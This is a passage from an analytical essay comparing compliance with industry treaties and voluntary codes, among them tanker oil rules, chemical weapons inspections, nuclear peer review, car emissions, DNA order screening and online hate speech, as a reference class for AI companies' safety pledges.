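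Financial incentives explain some of the pattern. Independent owners were paid for the oil they loaded, not the oil they delivered, so they gained nothing by keeping waste oil on board. Crude oil washing saved a tanker's operator about $9,000 a voyage, partly through lower repair costs. The treaty didn't require it on large tankers built from 1980 to 1982, but 95% of them had it. The ballast tanks cost owners money without saving them any, so they are better evidence that the treaty changed behaviour.

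Mitchell also considers whether American power, rather than the treaty, produced this result. The United States threatened to impose the equipment rule alone. But the country accounted for less than 5% of new tankers and less than 20% of world oil imports, so owners could have installed the equipment on only enough ships to serve American ports. Instead, tankers of all nations complied, including those whose governments had voted against the rule.

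The equipment rule worked better partly because there was much less to check. A tanker making ten trips a year could break the discharge limit 300 times in a thirty-year life but could break the equipment rule only once. An owner who wanted to leave out the tanks also needed a shipyard to build the vessel, a classification society to certify it and an insurer to cover it, and each would know about the breach. There were many fewer shipyards and certifiers than ships. Companies that sell chips or rent out data centres might be able to play a similar role for AI, though a certifier can see a ballast tank far more easily than a cloud provider can see whether a customer has tested a model properly.

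The inspectors' incentives also mattered. The best place to catch an illegal discharge was the port where the tanker went to load, since a ship that arrived with perfectly clean tanks must have dumped its oily water. But those ports were in oil-exporting countries, which cared little about pollution and feared that inspections would send tankers to a neighbour. Oil-importing countries cared more and could check equipment in their own ports. In 1982 fourteen European governments agreed that each would inspect a quarter of the ships that called at its ports. According to Mitchell's teaching case, they could also detain an offending ship until it no longer threatened the sea, a more immediate penalty than a fine after a long prosecution.

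Visible compliance also reassured competitors, because an owner who installed ballast tanks could confirm that rivals were paying for them too. A captain who kept oil on board, by contrast, had good reason to think that others were dumping theirs. An AI company that withholds a model is in the captain's position, since it can't tell whether rivals would do the same.

Formal compliance improved as inspectors gained experience. In reports to the International Maritime Organization, the share of ships with missing or inaccurate pollution certificates fell from 9% in 1984 to 1% in 1990. Estimated oil discharges from normal tanker operations fell from about a million tons a year in the 1970s to under 200,000 in 1989. Those estimates partly assume that ships complied, so they are weak evidence that the rules reduced pollution.

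### Chemical plants that admit inspectors

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, bans chemical weapons, which almost no company sells. It still depends on companies because many ingredients of these weapons have civilian uses. Thiodiglycol, for example, is used in inks and dyes and can be turned into mustard gas in one chemical step.

The treaty sorts such chemicals into three lists, or schedules. Schedule 1 covers weapons like sarin, which governments may allow only in very small amounts for purposes such as research. A plant must declare its work with a Schedule 2 chemical above a yearly threshold of one kilogram to one ton, depending on the chemical. For Schedule 3 chemicals, which industry makes in bulk, the threshold is 30 tons of production. Plants that make more than 200 tons a year of most other organic chemicals must also declare themselves, because some could switch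 to making weapons.

Companies send these declarations to their own government, which passes them to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague. OPCW inspectors visit some of the plants, on as little as 48 hours' notice for Schedule 2 sites and five days' notice for most others. They compare the plant and its records with the declaration and look for signs of Schedule 1 chemicals. Companies can protect trade secrets, for instance by keeping inspectors away from unrelated areas.

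The industry had good reasons to support this. Western companies had supplied the weapons programmes of Iraq and Libya in the 1980s, and those scandals, like the Bhopal disaster, embarrassed chemical makers who had done nothing wrong. The ban cost large companies almost nothing. They worried mainly that inspectors would leak commercial secrets, so they advised the negotiators and hosted trial inspections to help shape the procedures. They also stood to lose sales if their government stayed out, because the treaty bars members from trading Schedule 2 chemicals with non-members. When the US Senate hesitated over ratification in 1997, the Chemical Manufacturers Association warned that American companies could lose up to $600 million a year in exports.

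The OPCW carried out 241 industry inspections in 2019, according to its annual report, including 42 at Schedule 2 sites and 169 at plants that make unlisted organic chemicals. More than 4,000 of these unlisted-chemical plants were open to inspection, so at that rate a typical one would be inspected roughly once in 25 years. In more than two decades, the OPCW has not publicly reported any commercial plant making chemical weapons. The problems inspectors report tend to be mistakes in declarations, such as plants filing declarations they never needed to file.

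This record is consistent with nearly perfect compliance, but also with a few cheats never declaring their plants. Any member can demand a "challenge inspection" of an undeclared site, but none ever has. Companies have broken related rules, and in 2019 a Belgian court convicted three of them of sending isopropanol, an ingredient of sarin, to Syria without the required export licences. Routine plant inspections were not designed to catch this, because the offence was in shipping and isopropanol is not on the treaty's lists.

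Governments have a weaker formal record of compliance with the Chemical Weapons Convention than the companies. By 2019, only about 60% of member states had passed all the basic laws the treaty requires. Governments are also the reason the treaty's results are mixed. Members had destroyed all 72,000 tons of their declared stockpiles by July 2023, but Syrian forces used chemical weapons repeatedly after Syria joined in 2013, and Britain blamed Russia for a nerve agent attack in Salisbury in 2018.

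### What case histories can prove

The three treaties differ in almost every feature at once.

| | Ozone | Oil from tankers | Chemical weapons |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Producers | Under six major companies | Several thousand tankers, two-thirds with independent owners | About 5,000 inspectable plants |
| Compliant substitutes | Known, but mostly undeveloped in 1987 | Available for both rules | Seldom needed |
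| Cost to companies | High at first, with new profits for the leaders | $1,500 a voyage for ballast tanks; savings for some from keeping oil | Paperwork, visits and risk to secrets |
| Observability | High for total emissions, low for the culprit | Low for discharges, high for equipment | Moderate at declared plants, low elsewhere |
| Technical change | Fast once the treaty was signed | Slow | Moderate |
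| Formal compliance | Nearly complete | 99% of certificates in order by 1990 | High for plants, patchy for governments |
| Behavioural compliance | Very high, apart from CFC-11 | 94–98% for equipment, perhaps 50–85% for discharges | No known commercial weapons plant |
| Outcome | Ozone recovering slowly | Probably less oil | Stockpiles gone, some use continues |

A reader could credit any feature in this table with the result. Mitchell (2006) also points out in *Problem Structure, Institutional Design, and the Relative Effectiveness of International Environmental Agreements* that negotiators design a treaty to suit the problem in front of them. An easy problem can therefore produce both a strict treaty and good compliance, and people may then credit the treaty for compliance that the problem made easy. He compares ozone protection, where a few factories made CFCs, with the trade in endangered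 species, where millions of people could smuggle wildlife. That difference affected both how easily governments could enforce each treaty and which enforcement provisions they wrote into it.

His remedy is to compare agreements on similar problems, such as the several treaties that manage tuna fishing on the high seas. His own study of tankers comes close to doing this, so it is the strongest evidence here that observability matters. But observability was not the only difference between the two rules, because the equipment rule also left fewer chances to cheat and gave inspectors a stronger incentive.

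Case histories are good at showing mechanisms. DuPont's reversal shows that a dominant producer can come to support a rule against its own product, and the CFC-11 episode shows that factories can cheat while official reports indicate compliance. We can't infer from either case how often such things happen. The cases studied are also unrepresentative, because treaties that work tend to attract more historians than those that quietly fail. Dugoua describes the ozone treaty as a rare success.

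The effect on a forecast could be large. If two regimes in ten succeed, and scholars write up both successes but only two of the eight failures, a forecaster who reads all four histories would estimate a 50% success rate when the true rate is 20%. Nobody knows the true proportions for regimes that depend on companies, but the compliance rates from these three treaties are more likely to overstate than understate the average regime's compliance.

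## Case histories of codes run by companies themselves

Companies have also adopted codes of conduct without a treaty. Governments or a UN body often suggested these codes and sometimes drafted them, but at first each company largely decided how far to comply. There is enough evidence to compare six such codes. Ratings such as "high" and "fast" in the table are rough judgements, because nobody has measured these features on a common scale.

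| Code | Producers | Compliant substitute | Cost to companies | Observability | Technical change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nuclear plant safety, 1979 | All US operators, recently 27 companies | Running the same plant more carefully | High, partly repaid by fewer shutdowns | High for inspectors, low for the public | Slow |
| Warming gases from chip factories, 1999 | Five regional associations with most of world output | Cleaner gases and exhaust treatment | Moderate | Low without company data | Very fast |
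| Carbon dioxide from cars, 1998 | About a dozen European carmakers with most EU sales | Diesel engines, smaller cars | High | High in official tests, low on the road | Moderate |
| Screening of DNA orders, 2009 | Four companies lead the bulk market; about 200 make gene-length DNA | Refusing a few orders and filling the rest | Low | Low | Fast |
| Infant formula marketing, 1981 | A handful of companies with over half of world sales | Selling without advertising | High | High for public advertising, low for gifts to health workers | Slow for the product, fast for marketing |
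| Online hate speech, 2016 | Four companies at first; 96% of the EU market by 2019 | Removing a post and keeping the user | Moderate | High for reported posts, low for the rest | Fast |

### Nuclear operators that inspect one another

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island, in Pennsylvania, partly melted down. By the end of the year the companies that ran American nuclear plants had founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which sets operating standards and inspects plants against them. Every operator belongs to INPO. The federal regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), counted 27 members and said it was unusual for an industry to give a body so much authority to put pressure on its members.

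Operators accepted this because an accident at one plant could hurt all of them. American law makes them share the cost of damage to the public from any accident, beyond what the plant's own insurance covers. Devanney, a blogger and harsh critic of the NRC, calls this "a suicide pact" and argues that a plant outside INPO could hardly get insurance. That is his opinion, but the operators' mutual insurer has used INPO's grades in setting premiums, so a poor grade can make a plant's insurance more expensive.

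INPO's inspectors are experienced operators, many on loan from other companies. They visit each plant roughly every two years, after which INPO grades the plant and shares the grade with the industry's chief executives but not with the public. Between visits, INPO monitors data on equipment and events. The American Nuclear Society's *Jeff Place on INPO's strategy for industry growth* (2026) describes how a company can compare its reactors with one another and with the rest of the industry, and how INPO writes up an "area for improvement" when it finds a large enough gap.

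INPO can't fine a company or close its plant, but the NRC can do both. For years INPO criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania with little effect. In 1987 the NRC shut the plant after learning that operators had slept on duty. INPO then gave the directors a damning assessment, and the company's top executives left. Peer pressure seems to have worked much better once the regulator had acted.

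INPO's grades are confidential, so nobody outside the industry can work out what share of plants meets its standards, but the indirect evidence is good. By the industry's own figures, the typical American reactor had about seven unplanned automatic shutdowns a year in 1980 and fewer than one by about 2000. NEI's *The Nexus Between Safety and Operational Performance in the US Nuclear Industry* (2020) reports continued improvement over the next two decades. NEI, the industry's lobby group, credits the NRC and the operators' own safety culture as well as INPO. Owners also had a commercial reason to improve, since a reactor earns nothing while it is shut down.

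Government inspections give a less flattering but still reassuring picture. GAO (2006) reviewed the NRC's oversight of 103 reactors and counted more than 4,000 findings of shortfalls over about five years, nearly all of them minor. However, the NRC is not entirely separate from INPO, since the two jointly prepared *The United States of America Tenth National Report* (2026), the country's report to other governments on its nuclear safety.

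*Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance* (Simpson, Ortega and Trager, 2025) treats the nuclear and aviation industries as precedents for the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI developers. An important weakness of the nuclear precedent is that AI developers compete for the same customers, and much of what a peer inspector would need to see is commercially valuable. In 1979 most American nuclear operators were regional monopolies that sold electricity at regulated prices, so one operator lost little by showing another how it ran its plant.

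### Chipmakers and a fast-growing industry

Chip factories use perfluorocompounds (PFCs) to etch circuits and clean equipment. These gases warm the climate about 10,000 times as much as the same weight of carbon dioxide and can last in the air for thousands of years, according to an EPA announcement of a later agreement with 21 American chipmakers. The American industry began working with EPA on PFCs in 1996. In April 1999 the World Semiconductor Council, a group of national and regional industry associations, announced that it would cut PFC emissions to at least 10% below their 1995 level by the end of 2010, according to EPA's *Basic Information*. Korean and Taiwanese factories got later baselines because they had used negligible amounts of PFCs in 1995.

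The 10% cut was more demanding than it sounds because the industry was growing very quickly. A chart in EPA's *PFC Emission Reduction Partnership for the Semiconductor Industry* (2002) assumes growth of 16% a year. At that rate, emissions would have grown about ninefold in fifteen years (1.16^15). To end up 10% below the starting point, chipmakers would have had to avoid about 90% of the emissions otherwise expected in the final year.

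The industry cut its emissions by about three times as much as it had pledged. Its emissions fell by 32% worldwide and 31% in the United States, according to an industry announcement carried in Silicon Semiconductor's *Industry exceeds emissions targets*. European companies reported a 41% cut by 2010, according to Electronic Specifier's *European fluorinated greenhouse gas emissions cut by 42%* (2021).

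Semiconductor Digest attributes the result to factories replacing their older cleaning gases with nitrogen trifluoride and installing equipment that destroys the gases left in the exhaust. Nitrogen trifluoride is a powerful greenhouse gas, but it breaks down almost completely during cleaning, so little escapes. It also cleans faster, which offset some of the cost.

Rapid technical change probably helped here. Chipmakers re-equip their factories every few years, so they could adopt the new process when they were buying machines anyway. The goal also specified an amount of emissions rather than a method, so it still applied after the machines were replaced. AI safety commitments are harder to write in this way because there is no agreed unit for the danger a model poses.

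All the headline figures come from the industry. Companies mostly estimated their emissions from the amount of gas they used, and their associations added up the results. Scientists who measure PFCs in the atmosphere have often found more than official inventories account for, although aluminium smelters emit some of the same gases and it is hard to say whose figures are wrong. American law has required large chip factories to report their emissions since 2011, after the pledge had ended.

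The slides from 2002 describe the target as an "industry association goal, not individual company goal", so no single company could break it. The pledge also had gaps in coverage. While it was running, an EPA analysis warned that production was moving to contract manufacturers in China, Malaysia and Singapore. The Chinese association joined the council in 2007, and for the next decade the council also asked its members to report on factories they ran elsewhere.

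The council set a different kind of target for 2020, a 30% cut in emissions per square centimetre of silicon. Total emissions can rise under such a target if output grows fast enough. European companies still reported a 42% fall in their total emissions between 2010 and 2020.

### Carmakers and a visible failure

In March 1998 the European carmakers' association, ACEA, promised to reduce the carbon dioxide emissions of its members' new cars to an average of 140 grams per kilometre by 2008. That was 25% below the 1995 average of 186 grams, according to DieselNet, a website on emissions rules. Japanese and Korean carmakers promised to reach the same level in 2009. Together, the three groups of carmakers sold nearly every new car in the EU.

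Governments could check the companies' claims because official tests gave a figure for each model and national authorities recorded how many of each model went on the road. The European Commission's *Progress report on implementation of the Community's integrated approach* (2010) gives the results.

| Average grams of CO2 per km | 2000 | 2003 | 2007 | 2008 | 2009 | Promise |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
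| European carmakers | 169.2 | 162.5 | 157.0 | 152.3 | 145.1 | 140 in 2008 |
| Japanese carmakers | 179.6 | 172.0 | 159.5 | 153.7 | 142.6 | 140 in 2009 |
| Korean carmakers | 184.2 | 178.7 | 161.1 | 151.5 | 141.8 | 140 in 2009 |

The European companies cut 33.7 of the 46 grams they had promised, or about 73%. The Japanese and Korean companies missed their target by less than three grams, though the financial crisis helped them in the final year by changing which cars people bought.

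Progress at the halfway point did not reliably predict the final result. ACEA had aimed for 165–170 grams in 2003 and beat that comfortably, yet it missed the final target by the widest margin. The Korean companies had until 2004 to reach the same range, reached 167.5 grams, and later came closest to the final target. Much of the early European progress came from diesel engines, which emit less carbon dioxide per kilometre. Diesel's share of new cars rose from under a quarter in 1995 to about half in 2007, a switch that carmakers could not repeat. Meanwhile, buyers wanted heavier and more powerful cars, which made further cuts more expensive.

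People inside the Commission expected the failure. In about 2005 an official told Just Auto that the companies would end up at 145–148 grams and that this was "pretty common knowledge within the commission", but "politically incorrect" to say. Even that forecast was too optimistic. Progress was easy to observe, but this did little good because there was no penalty for falling short. The target was collective, so a carmaker that fell behind could leave the work to its competitors. Governments did not seem very determined either. Transport & Environment (2007), a campaign group, pointed out that the EU had postponed its own more ambitious target of 120 grams three times.

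In February 2007 the European Commission announced that it would seek a law. European carmakers had cut the average carbon dioxide emissions of their new cars by about 1.7 grams per kilometre a year since 2000, and over the next two years they cut them by about six grams a year. The Commission thinks carmakers may have started preparing for the new rules, but it also credits the recession and government schemes that paid people to scrap old cars. The law, passed in April 2009, set a limit of 130 grams for the average new car. The limit applied to 65% of each manufacturer's fleet in 2012 and all of it by 2015, with fines for companies that missed it. The Commission then stopped monitoring the voluntary promise. The industry's average fell below 130 grams in 2013.

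Some of this improvement happened only in the laboratory. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a research group, compared official test results with the fuel drivers used and found that real consumption was about 9% above the official figure in 2001 and about 40% above it in 2015. Carmakers had learned to prepare cars for the test, so the official figure, though public and independent, became less informative as more depended on it. AI developers who know which tests will be used to evaluate their models face the same temptation to prepare for them.

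### DNA makers and the orders they screen

Several hundred companies make DNA to order for researchers. Some sequences could help a customer build a dangerous pathogen, so in 2009 five companies founded the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, whose members agree to check both the sequence and the customer before shipping an order. According to *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies*, the founders acted partly so that any government requirements would be well reasoned, which means they were trying to shape a law as well as avoid one.

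The gene synthesis consortium had 23 members by 2022 and tested companies when they joined but not again, according to *Security Screening in Synthetic DNA Synthesis* (2022) by EBRC, an American research group. The consortium estimates that its members have about 80% of the world's gene synthesis capacity. EBRC cautions that nobody knows what percentage of the synthetic DNA on sale has been screened.

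Other estimates depend heavily on what people count. Hovde, Weathers and Franz (2026), in *Competitive Compliance*, report that about four companies control a large part of the bulk market and that experts think 20% of orders go unscreened. Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues (2026), in *Compounding Asymmetries in Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, count more than 700 providers of all kinds and find that only a small fraction have screening that an outsider can identify. Both estimates could be right, since large companies screen more often and take most of the orders. High coverage by sales still leaves a gap, because a malicious customer needs only one willing supplier.

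Screening is cheap compared with the other codes' requirements. Free software can check sequences. Checking a customer costs about $14 when a person does it and $1.18 with help from AI, according to a study cited in *How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain* (2026) by IFP, a Washington think tank. But IFP argues that companies gain almost nothing from screening, because the benefits go to society and investigators would struggle to trace misused DNA back to its maker. Gammack, who runs a DNA company, complains in *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System* that a competitor that skips screening may win the order.

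Few outsiders have tested whether companies do what they say. In the best-known public test, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, with the FBI's approval, sent 38 providers orders that screening should have stopped; 36 shipped them and two caught them. People in the field have argued over the methods of such tests, and a company that fails may screen badly rather than not at all. But IFP reports that several unpublished studies done with industry and government confirmed that screening is inadequate.

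Surveys give a more favourable picture, probably because careful companies are more willing to answer. Researchers approached 56 providers and other organisations for *Screening State of Play*, but only 18 took part, and 14 of those belonged to the consortium. According to *Creating Enforceable Biosecurity Standards for Nucleic Acid Providers*, the underlying problem is that there is no agreed way to verify that a provider screens effectively.

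Partial compliance with screening may help much less than it did with carmakers, where each gram of emissions cut made a difference. In IFP's model, raising the share of providers that screen from 10% to 20% makes almost no difference, while the benefit grows quickly beyond 50–60%. The promise to withhold a dangerous AI model, which outside suppliers can also undo, may have a similar threshold.

American law still does not require every provider to screen. Two administrations have told researchers with federal grants to buy from companies that do, but the health department says agencies have not yet revised or replaced the 2024 framework that defined adequate screening. In 2026, members of Congress and California's legislature proposed making screening compulsory. Many of the companies want such a law because it would also bind the competitors who undercut them.

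### Formula makers after forty years

In the 1970s, campaigners accused infant formula makers of persuading mothers in poor countries to give up breastfeeding for a product that many had to mix with unsafe water. They began a boycott of Nestlé, the largest maker, in 1977. In May 1981 the World Health Assembly, which governs the World Health Organization (WHO), adopted the International Code of Marketing of Breast-milk Substitutes by 118 votes to one, with only the United States voting against.

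The code bars companies from advertising formula to the public, giving free samples to mothers and promoting it through clinics. It is a recommendation that governments were supposed to turn into national law, but under it manufacturers must also monitor their own marketing whether or not their governments act. Nestlé agreed in 1984 to follow the code, and campaigners ended the boycott. They resumed it four years later, accusing the company of still flooding hospitals with free formula.

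The best company-by-company measurements come from the Access to Nutrition Initiative, a Dutch non-profit independent of the formula industry. It scores the largest formula makers by examining their written policies and sending researchers to study their marketing in selected countries. Danone's score rose from about 46% in 2018 to about 68% in 2021, and Nestlé's rose from about 45% to 57%. These were the two highest scores in both years, but in 2021, forty years after the code was adopted, no company fully complied with it.

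Companies lose marks partly because their policies promise less than the code requires, so a score of 68% doesn't mean that 68% of a company's advertisements or clinic visits followed the rules. Several policies exempt milk for children over one, or apply the strictest rules only in poorer countries. A company can therefore follow its own policy and still breach the code. Seoul signatories also write their own frameworks, so they too can promise less than the commitments require.

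Parents' experience suggests that the marketing never stopped. In a WHO and UNICEF survey of 8,500 parents and pregnant women in eight countries, published in 2022, 51% said formula companies had targeted them. The companies have a strong incentive to keep marketing, because the market is worth about $55 billion a year. Campaigners can easily photograph a billboard, but they rarely see a gift to a midwife or an online advertisement aimed at one pregnant woman. Formula has changed slowly since 1981, but companies have moved much of their marketing to social media, which nobody anticipated when drafting the code.

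By 2022, 144 of 194 countries had put at least part of the code into law, but WHO counted only 32 whose laws closely matched it.

### Platforms and reported hate speech

Facebook, Microsoft, Twitter and Google's YouTube agreed to the hate speech code with the European Commission in May 2016. They promised to review most reports of illegal hate speech within 24 hours and to remove posts that broke the law. Google, Microsoft and Facebook's owner, Meta, later signed the Seoul commitments, and Twitter, now called X, merged in 2025 with xAI, another Seoul signatory. By 2019 the services covered by the code had 96% of the European market, according to the European Commission's *Assessment of the Code of Conduct on Hate Speech on line* (2019).

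Non-profit groups test the companies by reporting posts they consider illegal, posing at first as ordinary users, and recording what happens. In the first round, twelve groups sent 600 reports. In the seventh, in spring 2022, 36 organisations in 21 countries sent 3,634.

| Results published | Reported posts removed | Reports reviewed within 24 hours |
| --- | --- | --- |
| December 2016 | 28% | 40% |
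| June 2017 | 59% | 51% |
| January 2018 | 70% | 82% |
| February 2019 | 72% | 89% |
| June 2020 | 71% | 90% |
| October 2021 | 63% | 81% |
| November 2022 | 64% | 64% |
| April 2026 (new method) | 61% | 58% |

The companies missed the review target in 2016 and have met it ever since, because it requires them to review only a majority of reports within a day. A company could meet it in 2022 while performing much worse than two years earlier. Removal has no numerical target. Some posts that the groups report may be lawful, so even a company that complied perfectly might not remove 100% of them. In 2022 Facebook disputed 15.5% of the reports it received.

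Removal rates also differed widely between companies. According to the European Commission's *Countering illegal hate speech online* (2022), YouTube removed 90.4% of reported posts, Facebook 69.1% and Twitter 45.4%. YouTube had removed only 58.8% a year earlier, so a company's rate in one year is a poor guide to its rate in the next. The removal rate was also 25 percentage points higher for posts reported through special channels for trusted organisations than for posts reported by ordinary users.

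Companies usually knew roughly when the tests would happen, because the Commission told them the general period. *The role of civil society organisations in co-regulating online hate speech* (Michalon, 2025) quotes a participant as saying that in the companies' offices "no one takes sick leave or goes on holidays" during testing. Several groups therefore ran their own tests at other times, with EU funding. The companies generally responded more slowly outside the official periods. In one such project, platforms assessed 98% of reports from Estonia and Slovakia but only 2% of those from Romania, though the samples were small, with between 48 and 122 reports per country. A larger project, with at least 1,700 cases per platform, found that in 2023–24 most companies fell well short of their commitments. The official figures are not the industry's own, but they probably reflect better performance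 than was usual outside the test periods.

Legal pressure changed over the same years. Incitement to hatred was already a crime across the EU, and in 2017 Germany passed a law that threatened platforms with fines of up to €50 million if they systematically failed to deal with illegal posts. Removals more than doubled between 2016 and early 2018. By the spring of 2022 the EU had settled on the Digital Services Act, a law on how platforms handle illegal content, and companies could no longer prevent it by behaving well. The slower reviews that year fit the theory that companies make the most effort while legislators are undecided. The evidence is thin, though, since TikTok's reviews became faster over the same period and companies may have had other reasons to cut back.

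The Commission brought a revised code under the Act in January 2025, and the largest platforms now face yearly independent audits of their commitments. *Online Hate Moderation* (Szczepanski, 2026) reports that platforms removed 60.6% of reported posts in the first results, published in April 2026, and describes this as a slight decline. However, the European Commission's *First results published under the revised Code of Conduct* (2026) warns that the new method makes comparison with earlier rounds invalid. Most platforms disputed many cases or classed them as errors, and many of the errors seem to have come from testers using the wrong reporting channel. Legal backing has not yet produced a clear improvement, but the new system has had only one round.

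### Outside checks and legal backing

The six codes differ in whether anyone outside the industry checked compliance and whether a law stood behind the promise.

| Code | Outside check | Law behind the code | Promise | Delivered | Source of the figure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nuclear safety | Yes, by federal inspectors | Yes | Meet INPO's standards | Grades secret; shutdowns fell from about seven a year to under one by 2000 | Industry |
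| Hate speech | Yes, at roughly known times | Yes, and stronger from 2025 | Review most reports within 24 hours | 40% in 2016, 90% in 2020, 64% in 2022 | Non-profits and public bodies |
| Infant formula | Yes, in selected countries | In some countries | Follow all the marketing rules | Best score 68% in 2021 | Non-profit |
| Car emissions | Yes, from official data | Only after the failure | 140 grams by 2008 | 73% of the promised cut | Governments |
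| Chip-factory gases | No | No | 10% cut by 2010 | 32% cut | Industry |
| DNA screening | Only occasional tests | No general duty | Screen every order | Perhaps 80% of orders; 2 of 38 test orders caught | Expert estimate; researchers |

The two codes without a regular outside check produced both the best and the worst results. Chipmakers had a good compliant substitute, and their success would probably hold up even if they had misreported a fair amount, since they claimed three times the cut they had promised. DNA companies looked almost as good until somebody sent them test orders, which showed otherwise. From the industry's own figure alone, a forecaster would have recorded a compliance rate of about 80%. A reference class should therefore give self-reported rates less weight, particularly where a breach is hard to see.

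Outside checks did not produce compliance by themselves. The carmakers fell behind publicly, and campaigners have monitored formula makers for decades. Checks seem to help most when somebody can act on the findings, as the NRC could at Peach Bottom. Unlike the other monitors, INPO's inspectors also had full access to the plants and enough experience to understand what they saw.

The effect of legal backing is harder to assess because legislators often step in where a voluntary code is failing. Carmakers improved faster once a law was coming, but a recession arrived at the same time. The hate speech code worked best under the threat of stricter law and less well once that law was certain. The chipmakers' pledge worked without any law behind it, which suggests that a cheap technical fix can matter more than enforcement.

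When laws followed these codes, they took a long time. A regulation replaced the carmakers' promise after eleven years, and the hate speech code was brought under the Digital Services Act after almost nine. DNA companies have screened orders under their own code for seventeen years, and Congress has still not made screening compulsory.

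## Statistical studies of voluntary programmes

Chipmakers cut their emissions by about three times what they had promised, but nobody knows how much they would have cut without the pledge. Statistical studies are designed to answer that kind of question by comparing companies that joined a programme with similar companies that did not, over the same years. They therefore measure a programme's effect as well as its members' compliance.

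Most of the best evidence comes from American chemical plants, because factories above a certain size must report their toxic chemical releases to the EPA every year, whether or not their owners have joined a voluntary programme. The EPA has collected these reports since 1987 in a database called the Toxics Release Inventory.

### Responsible Care, from Bhopal to outside audits

The chemical industry's main programme, Responsible Care, grew out of the public reaction to the Bhopal accident. Between 1980 and 1990 the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30% to 14%, according to King and Lenox's *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000). In the industry's own polls, most people didn't distinguish one chemical company from another. In October 1989 the members of the Chemical Manufacturers Association ratified Responsible Care and made it a condition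 of membership.

The programme had six codes containing more than 100 management practices, covering matters such as emergency planning, pollution and the safety of distribution. The codes specified procedures but not results. The pollution code called for "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" without giving an amount, so a company could in principle satisfy it by using less paper in its offices. Like the Seoul signatories, each company set its own targets. It also graded its own progress and sent the association a report signed by its chief executive. The association could expel persistent offenders but never did. One of its board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". Companies had to adopt the codes to be members, so formal compliance was nearly automatic and indicates very little about what the plants did.

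The association tightened the programme twice. In 1996 it added a voluntary review in which other companies checked that a member had suitable procedures but did not look for breaches of the law or measure emissions. *Third Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado, 2013) reports that government rules covered 75% of the programme's original activities by 2002, up from 13% in 1988. A company could therefore meet most of the programme's requirements by obeying the law. In 2002 the association, by then called the American Chemistry Council, announced compulsory certification by independent auditors. Certification began in 2005, and every member had to complete its first audits by the end of 2007.

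### Slower progress among members

King and Lenox studied 3,606 plants owned by about 1,500 companies between 1987 and 1996. Only 130 of the companies were in Responsible Care in 1990 and 160 in 1996, but these members owned about a third of the plants. King and Lenox weighted each chemical by its toxicity, so that a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. They predicted each plant's emissions from its size and line of business, and scored the plant by how far its emissions were above or below the prediction.

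These studies are difficult mainly because companies choose whether to join. King and Lenox found that members were larger and better known than other companies, depended more on chemicals, and polluted more than others in the same line of business. That fits the theory of adverse selection, but a simple comparison would then mistakenly count members' existing pollution as an effect of the programme. King and Lenox therefore compared how quickly companies improved, after adjusting for size, visibility and starting emissions. Members improved more slowly, but the gap was small, about a ninth of the standard deviation in companies' yearly improvement.

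King and Lenox also ran a stricter test that adjusts for any lasting difference between companies, including unmeasured ones, by comparing each company with itself before and after it joined or left. Members still seemed to improve more slowly, but the difference was no longer statistically significant. Few companies joined or left after 1990, so the test had few such comparisons to draw on. King and Lenox are therefore cautious about saying that the programme did harm, but more confident that it did not speed up members' progress.

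Comparing members of Responsible Care with non-members makes the programme look less successful than the chemical industry's overall record does. The industry's toxicity-weighted emissions fell by nearly half over the period, but after 1990 the yearly improvement of non-members sped up by about 11 percentage points, while that of members sped up by less than two. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have helped by drawing activists' attention to the companies outside it, in which case the comparison understates what it achieved. Members may also have reported their emissions more carefully at the start, which would have made them look dirtier than they were.

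Gamper-Rabindran and Finger's *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution* deals with self-selection differently. It uses an instrument, a factor that makes a company more likely to join but has no direct effect on pollution at the plant in question. For example, if local politics forces a company to clean up its plant in New Jersey, joining the programme costs the company less because it has to do some of the work anyway. Its plant in Louisiana then becomes more likely to belong to a member, though nothing else there has changed. If companies that are more likely to join for reasons like this have cleaner plants elsewhere, the programme is probably the cause.

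This approach works only for companies with several plants. For the full sample, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger used other instruments, including whether a company had belonged to the trade association before Responsible Care existed.

The 2013 version covers 3,278 plants owned by 1,759 companies between 1988 and 2001. Members' plants released 15.9% more toxicity-weighted pollution than statistically equivalent plants owned by non-members, and their pollution intensity was 15.1% higher. Pollution at the average plant was falling by about 4% a year, so membership set back pollution reduction by roughly four years.

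The size of that increase is less certain than its direction. An earlier draft, which covered about 540 fewer plants, found no significant difference on average. The instruments would also give misleading results if a company that learned to pollute less at one plant used the same methods at its others, though Gamper-Rabindran and Finger tested for this and found no sign of it. The two research teams used different methods, and neither found evidence that Responsible Care reduced members' pollution in its first decade.

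### What members gained by joining

Members may have made less effort because joining reduced the pressure on them. Barnett and King, in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors*, found that the harm one chemical company's accident did to other companies rose after a major industry crisis and fell after the industry formed its programme. Regulators also seem to have put less pressure on members. Li and Khanna (2018), in *Does Voluntary Self-Regulation Provide Regulatory Relief*, found that members of Responsible Care received fewer planned safety inspections than non-members, and possibly more lenient ones. Li and Khanna focused on planned inspections because these are not triggered by a plant's recent record.

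If inspectors visit signatories less often, signing lowers p in the compliance condition and reduces the incentive to keep the promise. A government that tests AI developers less because they have signed a pledge could weaken compliance in the same way.

### Fewer accidents

Responsible Care did better on safety. *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013) covers 2,963 plants owned by 1,867 companies between 1988 and 2001. It counts accidents that killed at least one person or put three in hospital.

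In the raw figures, members' plants had 1.59 accidents per 100 plants a year, compared with 1.12 at other plants. But members' plants were also larger and more hazardous, so Finger and Gamper-Rabindran again needed an instrument. They used the share of a company's toxic emissions that consisted of hazardous air pollutants, which federal law required it to cut anyway. A high share made the programme's pollution code cheaper to follow, so the company was more likely to join. The share should not affect accidents directly, because equipment that cleans exhaust gases does not prevent falls or tank explosions.

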